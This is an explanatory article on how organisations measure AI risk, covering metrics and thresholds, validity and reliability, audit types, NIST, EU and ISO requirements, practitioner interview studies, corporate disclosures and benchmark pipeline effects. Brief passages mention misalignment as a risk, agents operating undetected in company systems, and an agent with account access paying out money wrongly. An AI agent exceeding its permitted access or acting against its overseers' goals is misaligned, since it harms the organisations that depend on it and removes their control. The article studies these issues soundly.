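# How organisations measure AI risk, and how far their evaluation results can be checked

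## What counts as evaluation evidence in AI risk management

AI risk management is the work an organisation does to find out how an AI system could cause harm, judge how serious the harm would be, and reduce it to a level the organisation will accept. The organisation may be a retailer that buys a chatbot, or a company that trains one of the most capable general-purpose models (a "frontier" developer). Both now support their decisions with numbers, such as a failure rate, a risk rating or a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a rule for marking the answers). A reader can learn little from the number alone. Evaluation evidence is the documented record of what someone tested on the system, how they tested it, what the result was and how uncertain it is.

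### Where measurement enters

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into five stages, adapted from ISO 31000, the general international standard on managing risk. The organisation first plans the exercise by setting its scope and the criteria for how much risk is acceptable. It then identifies what could go wrong, and analyses each possibility to estimate its likelihood and consequences. Next, it compares the estimate with the criteria and decides whether to accept the risk. If the risk is too high, the organisation treats it, for instance by adding a filter or narrowing what the system may do, until the remaining risk is acceptable. Monitoring and record-keeping continue throughout.

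"Evaluation" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. ISO 31000 uses "risk evaluation" for the step of comparing an estimated risk with the criteria to reach a decision. In AI work, "evaluation" nearly always means testing a model or system, which mostly informs the analysis that comes before that decision.

Risk also has to be measured again after the first evaluation. Once engineers have added a filter, someone has to test whether it worked, and a system's behaviour in daily use can drift away from its test results. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for testing both before deployment and regularly during operation. Its *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, divides risk management into four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Map establishes the context and the risks, Measure tests and tracks them, and Manage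 uses the results to decide whether to proceed and how to respond. Govern covers policies and responsibilities and runs through the other three.

### Construct, measurement, metric and threshold

A hypothetical mail-order shop allows refunds within 30 days and plans to let an AI assistant answer customers' questions. Its managers worry that the assistant will promise refunds the policy rules out, or refuse refunds the policy allows.

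The **construct** is the property they care about, adherence to the refund policy. The **measurement** is the procedure they use to assess it. Staff write 400 questions of the kind customers send, collect the assistant's answers, and have a reviewer mark each one as consistent with the policy or contrary to it. The **metric** is the quantity they compute from the marks, here the share of contrary answers, which is 12 out of 400, or 3%. The **threshold** is 2%, the highest share at which the managers had agreed beforehand to launch.

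People often confuse constructs, metrics and measurements. "The assistant is 97% accurate on policy" reports a metric from one particular measurement, although it sounds like a statement about the construct. NIST's *Metrology Center*, an online catalogue of ways to test AI systems, preserves some of these distinctions by labelling each entry either "metric" or "measurement method" and linking it to a broader characteristic such as safety or fairness. One of the metrics is the compliance rate, the percentage of prompts with which a model complies. A high rate suggests a helpful assistant if the prompts are ordinary customer requests, but a dangerous one if they ask for help with fraud.

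The threshold expresses the shop's risk tolerance, the level of risk the shop has said it will accept. Unlike the other three, it cannot come from testing, and another shop could reasonably choose 1% or 5%.

If the 400 questions were a random sample of everything customers might ask, a standard 95% confidence interval around the observed 3% would run from about 1.7% to 5.2%. The observed figure misses the shop's 2% target, but the true rate could still be slightly below 2%, or above 5%. Staff made up the questions rather than sampling them at random, so the real uncertainty is wider than the interval by an amount nobody has measured.

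### Validity, reliability and verifiability

The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), an international agenda for AI safety research, defines validity in its glossary as how well a tool measures what it claims to measure. When the target is an abstract property, this is usually called construct validity. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a brief for policymakers, adds that validity depends on the claim as well as on the test. The brief distinguishes a criterion, such as accuracy at arithmetic, which can be measured directly, from a construct, such as intelligence, which can only be inferred. Good arithmetic scores support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but they give very little support to the claim that it is intelligent. The brief's real-world example is GPQA, a respected science benchmark whose results, it argues, are often used to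 support inflated claims about reasoning. In the shop, likewise, the 3% may be fair evidence about refund answers but poor evidence that the assistant is "safe for customers".

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. The assistant may word its answers differently on a second run, and reviewers may disagree. Suppose a second reviewer marks the same 400 answers and also flags 12, but only 8 of these are answers that the first reviewer flagged. Both reviewers report a failure rate of 3%. They agree on 392 answers, or 98%, which looks excellent until one notices that almost every answer is fine and that two people flagging 3% at random would agree about 94% of the time. Cohen's kappa, one of the metrics in NIST's catalogue, corrects for this:

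κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. The shop's reviewers score (0.98 − 0.942) / (1 − 0.942), or about 0.66, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

A claim is verifiable if someone outside the team that made it can check it with the material available to them. Verifiability comes in degrees. An outsider who has the 400 answers and the marks can recompute the 3%, while one who has the questions and access to the same version of the assistant can run the whole test again.

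A result can have any one of these qualities without the other two:

- **Reliable only.** The shop copies its test questions word for word from its own policy page and gets a failure rate of 0.5% every time. Customers do not write like the policy page, so the figure misses the construct, and the shop keeps the file to itself.
- **Valid only.** An experienced employee reads 20 real refund conversations a week, chosen at random. This is the right thing to look at, but with so few conversations the rate can be zero one week and 10% the next, and the conversations are confidential.
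- **Verifiable only.** The shop publishes 20 questions about opening hours, with the answers and the marking script, and calls the result "policy accuracy". Anyone can confirm the sum. A second run gives a different figure, and neither run has anything to do with refunds.

In the second case, low reliability still limits validity. In classical test theory, the branch of statistics for exams and questionnaires, the correlation between a test's scores and any outside criterion cannot exceed the square root of the scores' reliability. The employee's weekly figure can be right on average even though any single week's figure is weak evidence. A score that was pure noise would have no validity.

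### Three meanings of "audit"

Each of these qualities invites a different kind of check, and people call all of the checks audits.

A *disclosure audit* compares published reports or claims with a list of what a reader would need in order to verify them. For the shop, the auditor would check whether the report gives the number of questions, their origin, the version of the assistant and the marking rules. The auditor does not need to run any tests, and a report can meet every requirement on the list even if the test it describes is useless.

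A *validity audit* tests the benchmark itself. *Auditing the Audit* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) studies one common form, the perturbation audit, in which the auditor edits test items in a controlled way to see how the score changes. Edits that change only the surface of an item should not affect the score, while edits that change the property under test usually should. In the shop's case, an auditor might reword a question about returning shoes after 40 days, which should not change the assistant's answer, and then change 40 days to 20, which should reverse it. Li and colleagues note that auditors can also test validity in other ways, such as checking whether scores correlate with other measures or agree with human judgement.

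In an *assurance audit*, which is closer to an accountant's work, a reviewer examines an organisation's systems, practices and claims, and reports a conclusion about them. The reviewer might interview the shop's managers, inspect its records and ask who had the authority to stop the launch. The conclusion may cover the test results, or only whether the shop followed its own procedures. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from "the model has been audited" unless they know which of these checks took place. They also need to know who did the work. Evaluation by a system's own developer is first-party, and evaluation by an outside body is third-party.

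### What laws and standards ask for

The main frameworks differ in legal force, but their demands for evidence are similar.

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023 for voluntary use, is the reference text in the United States. Under the Measure function, NIST asks organisations to document their test sets, metrics and tools, to test under conditions similar to deployment, to show that the system is valid and reliable, and to record how far the results generalise. Performance assessments should include measures of uncertainty, and organisations should document any risks they will not or cannot measure. NIST also asks for regular assessment by internal experts who were not front-line developers, by independent assessors, or by both, so internal review alone is enough. Although NIST wants an open and transparent process, the Measure subcategories call for documentation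 and not publication, so an organisation could meet them with records that no outsider sees.

On 9 December 2026 NIST released a draft successor to this text, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment (NIST, 2026). "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term a September 2026 executive order told federal agencies to use instead of AI, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The illustration NIST published with the draft still shows Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. A July 2025 White House plan had also instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as NIST notes at the head of its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). NIST has not yet finalised 2.0, so 1.0 remains the current version.

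Article 55 of the EU AI Act legally binds a small group of companies, the providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations belongs to this class. Providers must evaluate these models using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including documented adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks. Under the Act's timetable, these duties took effect in August 2025 and the European Commission's power to fine these providers took effect a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes in more detail how to meet the duties. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories write a risk framework and report on each model to the EU's AI Office. Providers may rely on the code to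 show compliance until a harmonised European standard exists.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, roles and procedures. Its clause on performance evaluation requires the organisation to decide what to monitor and measure, choose methods that give valid results, and keep documented evidence of the results. Certification bodies can certify an organisation against the standard, but the certificate covers the management system, not how a particular model behaves. Ziosi and colleagues observe that this standard and its companion on risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, mainly address narrow AI systems, which are built for a specific task, so they offer a frontier developer less guidance on testing than they offer an organisation using a narrow system.

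China's GB/T 45654 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services and took effect in November 2025. "GB/T" means that a national standard is recommended rather than mandatory.

None of these instruments requires a specific academic benchmark. Li and colleagues make this point about the EU Act, the NIST framework and the Chinese standard, which they say call for documented evaluation evidence. Theirs is a technical paper rather than a legal analysis, but the wording of Article 55 of the EU Act supports their reading, and ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the choice of method to the organisation. NIST's catalogue lists some benchmarks by name, including CrowS-Pairs, a test for social stereotypes, but NIST warns that a listing is not an endorsement.

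There are good reasons not to name a specific benchmark in law. A benchmark that suits a frontier model would be irrelevant to a refund assistant, and a law that named one could be out of date within a year or two. The drawback is that each organisation picks its own test, so readers have to judge the choice of test as well as the score, and two companies can both comply but produce figures that can't be compared.

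### From a test result to a risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety guide that Ziosi and colleagues draw on, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Song and colleagues likewise say the goal of risk assessment is to understand how severe and how likely a potential harm is. The shop's 3% measures how the assistant behaved on 400 questions, with one version of the software and one reviewer's marks, and does not measure the probability or severity of harm.

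To turn a failure rate into an estimate of risk, the shop needs facts that no test of the assistant can provide. If the test questions resemble those customers ask, a 3% failure rate means about 300 wrong answers a month when customers ask 10,000 refund questions, and one or two when they ask 50. Wrongly promising a refund may cost the shop the price of a pair of shoes, while wrongly refusing one may cost a customer money they are legally entitled to. How often customers lose money this way depends on whether they believe the assistant or ring the shop. For a frontier developer, the facts needed are harder to get. A high score on questions about cyberattacks shows what the model can answer, but the harm also depends on how many people would try to use those answers, what they could have done without the model, and how well their targets defend themselves.

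Song and colleagues note that developers often set their thresholds directly on evaluation results, so that a given score triggers a given safeguard. This is workable, and may be the only practical option when nobody can estimate likelihoods with confidence. But whoever picks the score has already made a judgement about likelihood and severity, even if they didn't write it down. Risk matrices and risk models are attempts to make that judgement explicit.

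## How teams and companies measure AI risk in practice

Interviews with people who build AI products suggest that much of their testing is informal, and that when it does produce a score, the team often can't say what should happen next. Researchers know less about companies as a whole, because they can rarely watch a company test its systems and have to rely on what it publishes or what its executives tell pollsters.

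### What product teams do

Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed account in *Results-Actionability Gap*. Between February and May 2025 they interviewed 19 people who build products on large language models, the text-generating models behind chatbots. The interviewees' employers ranged from firms of fewer than five people to Fortune 500 companies, and their products included a system that writes up clinical conversations, a voice interface for cars and a tool for legal research. Most interviewees used a model that another company had trained, so they were testing a whole product, meaning the model together with its instructions, the documents it searches and the screen the customer sees. The Novo Nordisk Foundation and Schmidt Sciences, both philanthropic funders, paid for part of the work.

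The researchers sorted what they heard into ten practices.

| Practice | What it involves | Interviewees who described it (of 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Informal "vibe checks" | Trying the product and judging the answers by feel | 12 |
| User feedback | Thumbs up or down, star ratings, watching people use the product | 17 |
| Expert evaluation | Asking lawyers or other specialists to judge answers, often repeatedly | 15 |
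| Automated tests | Benchmarks, standard metrics, or a second model that marks the answers | 13 |
| Extracting criteria | Turning a vague goal such as "useful" into something a person can judge | 14 |
| Choosing metrics | Picking numbers that colleagues can understand or act on | 14 |
| Building reusable tools | Turning one-off tests into a repeatable procedure | 11 |
| Aligning colleagues | Holding workshops to agree on what to test | 13 |
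| Documenting and sharing | Keeping test sets, definitions and reasons for later projects | 6 |
| Advocating | Winning time and money for evaluation | 10 |

The counts show how many interviewees mentioned a practice, so they are a poor guide to how common it is across the industry. The low count for documentation is still worrying, because a team that tests carefully but writes nothing down has no evaluation evidence to show anyone. One interviewee, who wanted her company to record why it had chosen each measurement, said that people were not used to documenting things.

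Thirteen interviewees had tried automated tests, but most were not very satisfied with them. Some used public leaderboards to shortlist models, but nobody ran a large general benchmark on the finished product, and one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for that purpose. Three used a second language model to mark the answers. Another interviewee rejected that approach because he couldn't trace how the marking model produced its marks.

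Teams also choose metrics with an audience in mind. A data scientist who worked on content moderation picked the F₁ score because her colleagues could grasp a single number, even if they didn't know what it meant. F₁ combines precision, the share of flagged posts that really break the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

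Anyone judging the risk needs to see a filter's precision and recall separately, because filters with the same F1 score can miss very different shares of rule-breaking posts. A filter with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 has an F1 score of 0.72, and so does one with a precision of 0.6 and a recall of 0.9. The first lets through 40% of the rule-breaking posts, while the second lets through 10%.

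A shortage of money or expertise does not explain these habits. Van der Maden and colleagues compare their results with an earlier study of Microsoft by Nahar and colleagues, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses. Teams there spent 76.6% of their effort on manual testing, 46.5% reported choosing metrics ad hoc, and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. These figures are self-reported rather than taken from time sheets, so they are less precise than the decimals imply. But Microsoft has far more infrastructure than most employers of Van der Maden's 19 interviewees, and its teams still did most of their testing by hand.

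A study by Zhou and colleagues from before the boom in language models found something similar. In their mostly academic sample, 71% trusted manual inspection over automated metrics. They also described a "kitchen sink" habit of computing every available metric, and 54% of their respondents believed in using as many as possible. The 2025 interviewees instead kept a few metrics they could act on.

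### Why teams write their own tests

Researchers have published many free tests that product teams could use, but few teams use them. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) explored why in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewing 12 people whose job was to measure these harms. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans a social group, shows it in a worse light than others, or fails to recognise that it exists. The interviews took place between June and August 2024. Microsoft Research ran the study, half of the interviewees worked at big technology companies, and many of the researchers had done this kind of testing themselves.

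All 12 had decided against using at least one public test, and five said they could not use any. The 12 knew of several, including CrowS-Pairs, the stereotype test in NIST's catalogue, but at most two of them used any given test.

Doubts about validity were one reason. One interviewee examined a dataset meant to measure gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of the samples merely contained words about gender. Others found rows with plainly wrong labels, which made them distrust the rest. Half of the interviewees were uneasy about using public benchmarks at all, because the questions may be in a model's training data, which developers seldom disclose.

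Everyone had also rejected tests that did not fit their product. A team with a workplace assistant, for instance, needed scenarios that come up at work. Many teams responded by writing their own tests from private data. This probably improves validity, since the questions match the product's setting, but outsiders cannot check the results because they see neither the questions nor the answers. Harvey and colleagues also warn that the public may not understand such tests.

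Reliability hardly affected these decisions. Interviewees said they cared about it, but none reported rejecting a test for giving unstable results, even though research documents this problem well. The researchers suspect that most tests had already failed on validity or fit before anyone considered their reliability.

Some interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. This is sensible when a team has limited time, but it means the harms a team measures will tend to be those it knows how to reduce. If a team has no figure for a harm, the reason may be that the harm is hard to fix, not that it is rare.

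### The argument over informal checks

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal judgement, or the "vibe check", is a necessary response to the way language models behave, and that researchers should help teams do it better instead of trying to replace it. Several people who do vibe checks consider them sloppy, and one of the 19 interviewees called his team's work "not at all scientific".

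They argue in part that a team must work out what a property is before measuring it. One interviewee kept a list of things he liked and disliked in the model's writing, then turned the list into explicit criteria. Another began by playing with the model to learn what to look for. He then generated many answers under different settings, put them in a spreadsheet and had users rate them. In both cases, the informal stage defined what the later, more formal test measured.

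The rest of the argument depends on four features of the technology and its market. Developers train models for general use, so a good general score doesn't guarantee that a model will work well in a particular product. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, and often no single answer is correct because users reasonably disagree about what is good. Familiar metrics such as accuracy tend not to reflect what users experience in an open-ended conversation. Finally, a busy team may spend more time learning a new evaluation tool than the tool saves.

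Zhou and colleagues saw manual inspection as a stopgap until better metrics arrived, and Nahar and colleagues treated it as a burden. There are stronger objections, some of them from the interviews. Of the 12 people who described vibe checks, only three could explain with any clarity what they did, and nobody else can repeat a procedure that its user can't describe. Developers also share blind spots. One team thought its chatbot's tone was fine until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising.

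Informal checks also often miss rare failures. Suppose the refund assistant gives a wrong answer 3% of the time and an employee tries it on 20 questions. The chance that the employee sees no wrong answers is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If the failure occurs once in a thousand answers, even 50 questions will miss it about 95% of the time. Informal checks are good at revealing common faults but poor at establishing that a serious fault is rare, which is usually what a risk decision depends on.

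Van der Maden and colleagues agree with the earlier researchers that teams should write down their criteria and make their checks repeatable. They disagree only over whether the interpretive part will ever become unnecessary, and they acknowledge that their own background, partly in design research, inclines them to see the difficulty as permanent. Interviews from early 2025 can't settle that question, particularly because the models and the tools for marking their answers have changed a good deal since. In risk management, informal checks are a sound way to decide what to test, but teams still need a count to apply a threshold such as the shop's 2%.

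### Scores that lead to no decision

Seventeen of the 19 interviewees had collected results they could not turn into an improvement. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the "results-actionability gap" and present it as their main finding. The other four challenges they report are agreeing on the aim of the evaluation (10 interviewees), defining what to measure (13), choosing a method (13), and technical or staffing obstacles (10).

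The gap arises partly because genuine feedback can still be vague. Developers cannot tell from the word "patronising" whether to change the instructions, the length of the answers or the order of the conversation. A precise score has a similar weakness, because it counts failures without showing which of the product's many parts caused them. If the refund assistant refuses a customer who is returning shoes after 20 days, the prompt, meaning the standing instructions to the model, may have left out the 30-day rule. The retrieval step, which searches the shop's files and passes the relevant page to the model, may have fetched last year's policy. Or the model may have misread the right page.

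Separating the possible causes takes further tests. The shop could give the model the correct page directly, and if the answer was then right, the retrieval step was probably at fault. One interviewee said they had to build a separate set of tests because the problem came from a combination of six components. Others gave up and started again, which they found easier than tracing the fault.

Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that teams plan for likely failures before they build, keep short records of what they tried, and change one component at a time. They drew this advice from teams that seemed to be coping better, but they did not test whether it works. Teams that change one component at a time also need a test large enough to show whether each change helped. If the shop rewrites its prompt and failures fall from 12 in 400 to 8 in 400, the improvement could easily be luck.

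Some of the examples are more about a missing threshold than about tracing faults. An interviewee at a large software company held a session to decide what her colleagues wanted to measure. They chose "groundedness", whether the customer's documents support the answer, mainly because the product managers objected to it least. When she asked what they would do if the score were 0.5, the best reply was that they would "monitor for trends". When she asked whether they would ever withdraw the product over a bad score, nobody answered. Better diagnostic tools would not have helped, because the company had never said how much risk it would accept. Another interviewee described managers who heard about a problem late in development and launched anyway, promising to deal with it afterwards.

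### Reports under the Hiroshima Process

Interviews with a few dozen people can show how evaluation goes wrong but not how often. Organisations' reports about themselves give a wider view, and the most structured collection comes from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative that produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental body funded by its member states, built a reporting framework for the code at the G7's request and publishes the reports. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* (2026) examines 31 of them, filed between June and September 2026.

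Their first detailed results, in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), concern AI agents, which are systems that can carry out tasks with software tools. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of these report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, and 16 explain how agents fit into their risk management over a system's life. Only eight describe assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to. Assessing the whole system matters because the harm an agent can do depends heavily on its connections. For example, a refund assistant that misreads the shop's policy gives a customer wrong information, and if it has access to the shop's bank account, it can also pay out the money.

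The other 18 organisations may assess the whole system without having mentioned it, and the eight may do so less thoroughly than they suggest. OECD analysts counted descriptions of practices, and an accurate description of risk assessment need not include any test results.

These reports are hard to compare with the previous year's. Organisations published 25 reports in 2025, the framework's first year. Nineteen organisations had filed by April, and the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI* describes them as a mix of large technology firms and smaller advisory or research institutions from countries including Japan, the United States, Germany and Romania. A later OECD analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations. Brookings, a Washington think tank, counted 39 questions in seven sections on the form. A summary from UDLAP, a Mexican university, notes that most of the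 2025 reports described risk management in high-level terms with few quantitative metrics, and that the loose format made them difficult to compare.

In 2026 the OECD simplified the form, partly to attract smaller firms, and combined tick-box answers with free text for several questions. This makes it easier to count who reports what. But a higher count in 2026 would not show that practice had improved, because the respondents have changed and people usually claim more practices when they tick a prepared list than when they write from memory. The MIT researchers whose study comes next also point out that the reports are voluntary, self-attested and unverified.

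### What companies disclose

Organisations that volunteer a report on their AI governance are unlikely to be typical. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), most of them at the research group MIT FutureTech, avoided this problem by choosing the companies themselves. They took the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and drew another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They searched 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. A language model coded the relevant passages, and a person reviewed every classification.

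Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. The researchers estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none, with a 95% confidence interval from 54% to 70%. For this estimate, they counted each randomly drawn company nine times because it represented nine companies of its size. Sampling error alone could explain the width of the interval, so it probably doesn't account for documents the researchers missed or passages they misread.

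A company that acknowledged no AI risks could still be using AI. The researchers classified 96 of the top 100 companies and 90 of the others as using it in their products, services or operations. Among the top 100, 41% acknowledged discrimination and 35% weapons and cyberattacks, but none acknowledged that companies might race to deploy AI at the expense of safety. Saeri and colleagues found no correlation between how severe 272 experts thought a risk was and how many companies mentioned it. Eleven of 13 developers of general-purpose models acknowledged discrimination, but only two (15%) acknowledged misalignment, the risk that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users.

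These findings cover only what companies say. A company counted as acknowledging a risk if it published one sentence recognising that the risk exists, even if it had done nothing about it. A company that measured its failure rate every week but published nothing would count as not acknowledging the risk. Saeri and colleagues accept that disclosure is an imperfect proxy, which can overstate or understate what a company does.

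They came closest to examining measurement when they tried to match each risk with the steps a company had taken against it, but had to abandon the attempt because companies rarely gave enough detail. Of the top 100 companies, 71 reported some kind of mitigation and 68 acknowledged a specific risk, so at least three reported a mitigation without naming any of the 24 risks it might address. Readers cannot judge whether a mitigation worked if they cannot tell which risk it was meant to reduce.

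Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design, and some of the companies in the sample help to fund MIT FutureTech. The researchers report that no funder influenced how they collected or analysed the data. The study sampled companies by market value in December 2025, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were privately held at the time. It is better evidence about large companies in general than about frontier developers, whose published model reports have been audited separately.

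British annual reports show a similar pattern. Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used language models to classify 9,821 reports from 1,362 companies listed in the UK. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports gave substantive information about the risk, roughly one in ten of those that mentioned it. Seven of the 9,821 reports disclosed an actual harm. When Jaworski checked the method against 474 passages labelled by people, it found most of the relevant passages but agreed only moderately with the human labels. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the gap between 41% and 4% is too wide for that to matter much.

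### What executives tell surveyors

Surveys can reveal practices that companies do not publish, if respondents know about them and are willing to disclose them. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2026) released one such survey on 15 September 2026. It covered 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars, according to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* by Neely (2026), an adviser on AI governance.

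Of the respondents, 98% said their company had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% said their company could not detect unauthorised AI agents in its systems. Even if every company without a policy is among that 26%, at least 24% of the companies have a policy but cannot detect one obvious way of breaking it. About half of those testing or using agents had not updated their governance to cover them. An AI incident with material negative effects was reported by 36%, and 47% knew that their organisation had bypassed its governance process to deploy AI faster. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) also reports the 47% figure.

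Where companies in the survey carried out formal assurance reviews, which examine a planned AI deployment before it goes ahead, 92% found problems, and according to Neely the reviews changed decisions about deployment. This is some of the only evidence from large companies that checking makes a difference, but the figure is difficult to interpret. If 92% is a share of companies, it would include a company that found one minor fault in fifty reviews. Companies may also send their most doubtful projects for review, in which case the rate for all projects would be lower. EY also sells assurance services, and this commercial interest is a good reason to want the number of reviews and a list of what they found, though it does not make the finding wrong.

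Other surveys on the same theme have produced very different numbers. In a survey of 235 security chiefs and senior colleagues by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, 95% doubted that they could detect or contain misuse of AI agents, Dataconomy reports. A Cloud Security Alliance survey of 418 IT and security staff found that 82% of enterprises had agents they had not known about, according to The Paypers. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and technology leaders in 24 countries, and 21% said their organisation had a mature governance model for agents. In a separate survey of 1,754 leaders, EY and Oxford Economics found that 6% could monitor, detect and recover across most or all of their agents, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026).

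These results do not necessarily contradict one another. Having a policy is much easier than having a mature governance model, and detecting an unauthorised agent is a narrower task than detecting or containing any misuse. The respondents also differ, since a security chief hears about more intrusions than an executive who approves budgets. The sponsors differ too. Saviynt sells software for controlling access to company systems, and Token Security, which commissioned the Cloud Security Alliance survey, also sells security products. Each of the five surveys measures something slightly different, so their percentages are not interchangeable, although headlines tend to treat them all as measurements of "AI governance".

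### Self-report bias and the questions nobody has asked

Nearly everything in this section comes from people describing their own conduct or their employer's. Such accounts can differ from the conduct itself in a consistent direction, which researchers call self-report bias. Respondents may want to look responsible, or may not know what happens elsewhere in the company. Those who agree to take part may also be unrepresentative. Van der Maden and colleagues recruited through professional networks and suspect that they mostly reached people already interested in evaluation and missed teams that had given it up. Harvey and colleagues had a low response rate, so they decline to estimate how common their interviewees' problems are.

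The bias affects some answers more than others. An executive has little to gain by admitting that the company bypassed its own rules, so the 47% figure may well be an underestimate. Claiming to have a policy is easy and flattering, so the 98% figure is more suspect. For the same reason, interviewees who criticised their own testing are more believable than an organisation that reports doing "risk assessment". A sponsor with something to sell can bias the results in the opposite direction by wording the questions so that problems sound widespread.

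None of these researchers watched anyone test a system, inspected a company's test questions or reran a test. The interviewers heard detailed accounts of measurement, and the Microsoft survey covered how teams divide their effort and choose their metrics. The OECD collects descriptions of practice. Saeri and colleagues studied public statements about risk, as did Jaworski, and the executive surveys mostly cover policies and controls. Van der Maden and colleagues suggest that researchers should observe teams at work, which would be slow and depend on companies giving them access.

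A better questionnaire would be cheaper. As far as the published results go, nobody has put these questions to a broad sample of companies:

- How many cases did you test, and where did they come from?
- Did two people mark the same answers, and how often did they agree?
- Did you run the test more than once, and how much did the score move?
- Did you choose the threshold before you saw the result?
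- When your supplier updated the model, did you test the product again?
- How did the failure rate in testing compare with the rate in daily use?
- How many launches have you delayed or cancelled because of a test result?
- Could someone outside the company recompute the score from what you kept?

A company could look up factual answers to most of these questions, so they leave less room for flattering guesses than asking whether its governance is "mature". The EY finding on assurance reviews relates to the question about launches, but it doesn't include the number of reviews or cancelled deployments. If a company couldn't answer the other questions, that would suggest gaps in its records.

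## How a score is produced and what can change it

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the evaluation pipeline, the procedure that turns test questions into a number. The pipeline involves many small decisions, such as how to word the instructions and what to do with an answer that the marking software cannot read. Changing one of these decisions can change the score a lot, even when the model stays the same. Even a faultless pipeline leaves some uncertainty, because a test covers only a sample of what users might ask.

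### The five stages

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, write a score as a chain of functions:

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

In the formula, S is the score and m is the model. The formula works from the inside out, with each stage using the previous stage's output. The refund assistant from the earlier example passes through the same stages.

| Letter | Stage | In the refund test |
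|---|---|---|
| D | Dataset: the questions and the answer key | 400 customer questions and the shop's refund policy |
| P | Prompt: the instructions and layout in which the model receives each question | "Answer the customer politely", followed by the question |
| I | Inference: the settings under which the model generates its answer | A limit on the length of the answer |
| E | Extraction and scoring: finding the answer in the model's text and marking it | A reviewer marks each answer as consistent with the policy or contrary to it |
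| A | Aggregation: combining the marks into one figure | 12 contrary answers out of 400, or 3% |

Two laboratories can therefore report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark without either of them making a mistake in arithmetic.

### An audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks

Berriche and colleagues at the Qatar Computing Research Institute used this formula to audit eight public benchmarks of cybersecurity skill. They ran 48,662 questions from 23 tasks on 10 models, mostly in April and May 2026. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, four general models that anyone can download and four that specialise in cybersecurity.

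The researchers compared the documentation and released code of eight benchmarks on nine settings each, 72 in all. The documentation left 36 settings undefined and conflicted with the code on another eight, so an outsider using only the documentation could have reproduced 28. The researchers also identified 15 "failure modes", recurring features of a procedure that can change the score without any change in the model's ability, and checked every benchmark for each one. They found a failure mode in 34 of these 120 checks, with at least two in every benchmark.

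**Dataset.** In four of the cybersecurity benchmarks, more than 95% of the questions mainly required recalling a fact, while in a fifth, AthenaBench, more than 95% required analysis. Two cybersecurity scores may therefore measure quite different skills. The answer keys also contain errors. One question asks for the total length of an internet packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data. The key gives 60 bytes instead of 52, so a model that answers correctly loses the mark.

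To find such errors, the researchers flagged questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the answer key marked it wrong. An automated checker compared 998 of these with authoritative sources and found the key wrong on 238 (23.8%) and right on 653. The error rate across the benchmarks is probably much lower, because the checker was given only questions on which many models disagreed with the key.

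**Prompt.** The prompt for CyberMetric, a multiple-choice benchmark, specifies the answer format "ANSWER: X", where X stands for the chosen letter. Gemma-4 copied the X literally on 404 of 500 questions. Foundation-Sec, a specialist model, returned nothing on 490 and scored 1.0%, against a median of 91.9% for the models that followed the instruction correctly. After the placeholder was removed, all four affected models gave valid answers.

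**Inference.** The largest loss at this stage came from RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. Its released code uses a line break as the "stop sequence", the string that ends the model's answer as soon as it appears. That works for a model that replies with a single letter, but Qwen3.6 writes out its reasoning first and reaches a line break before it gets to an answer. The software cut it off there and passed an empty text to the extraction step. The scorer marked these empty texts wrong, so Qwen3.6 scored 0.0%.

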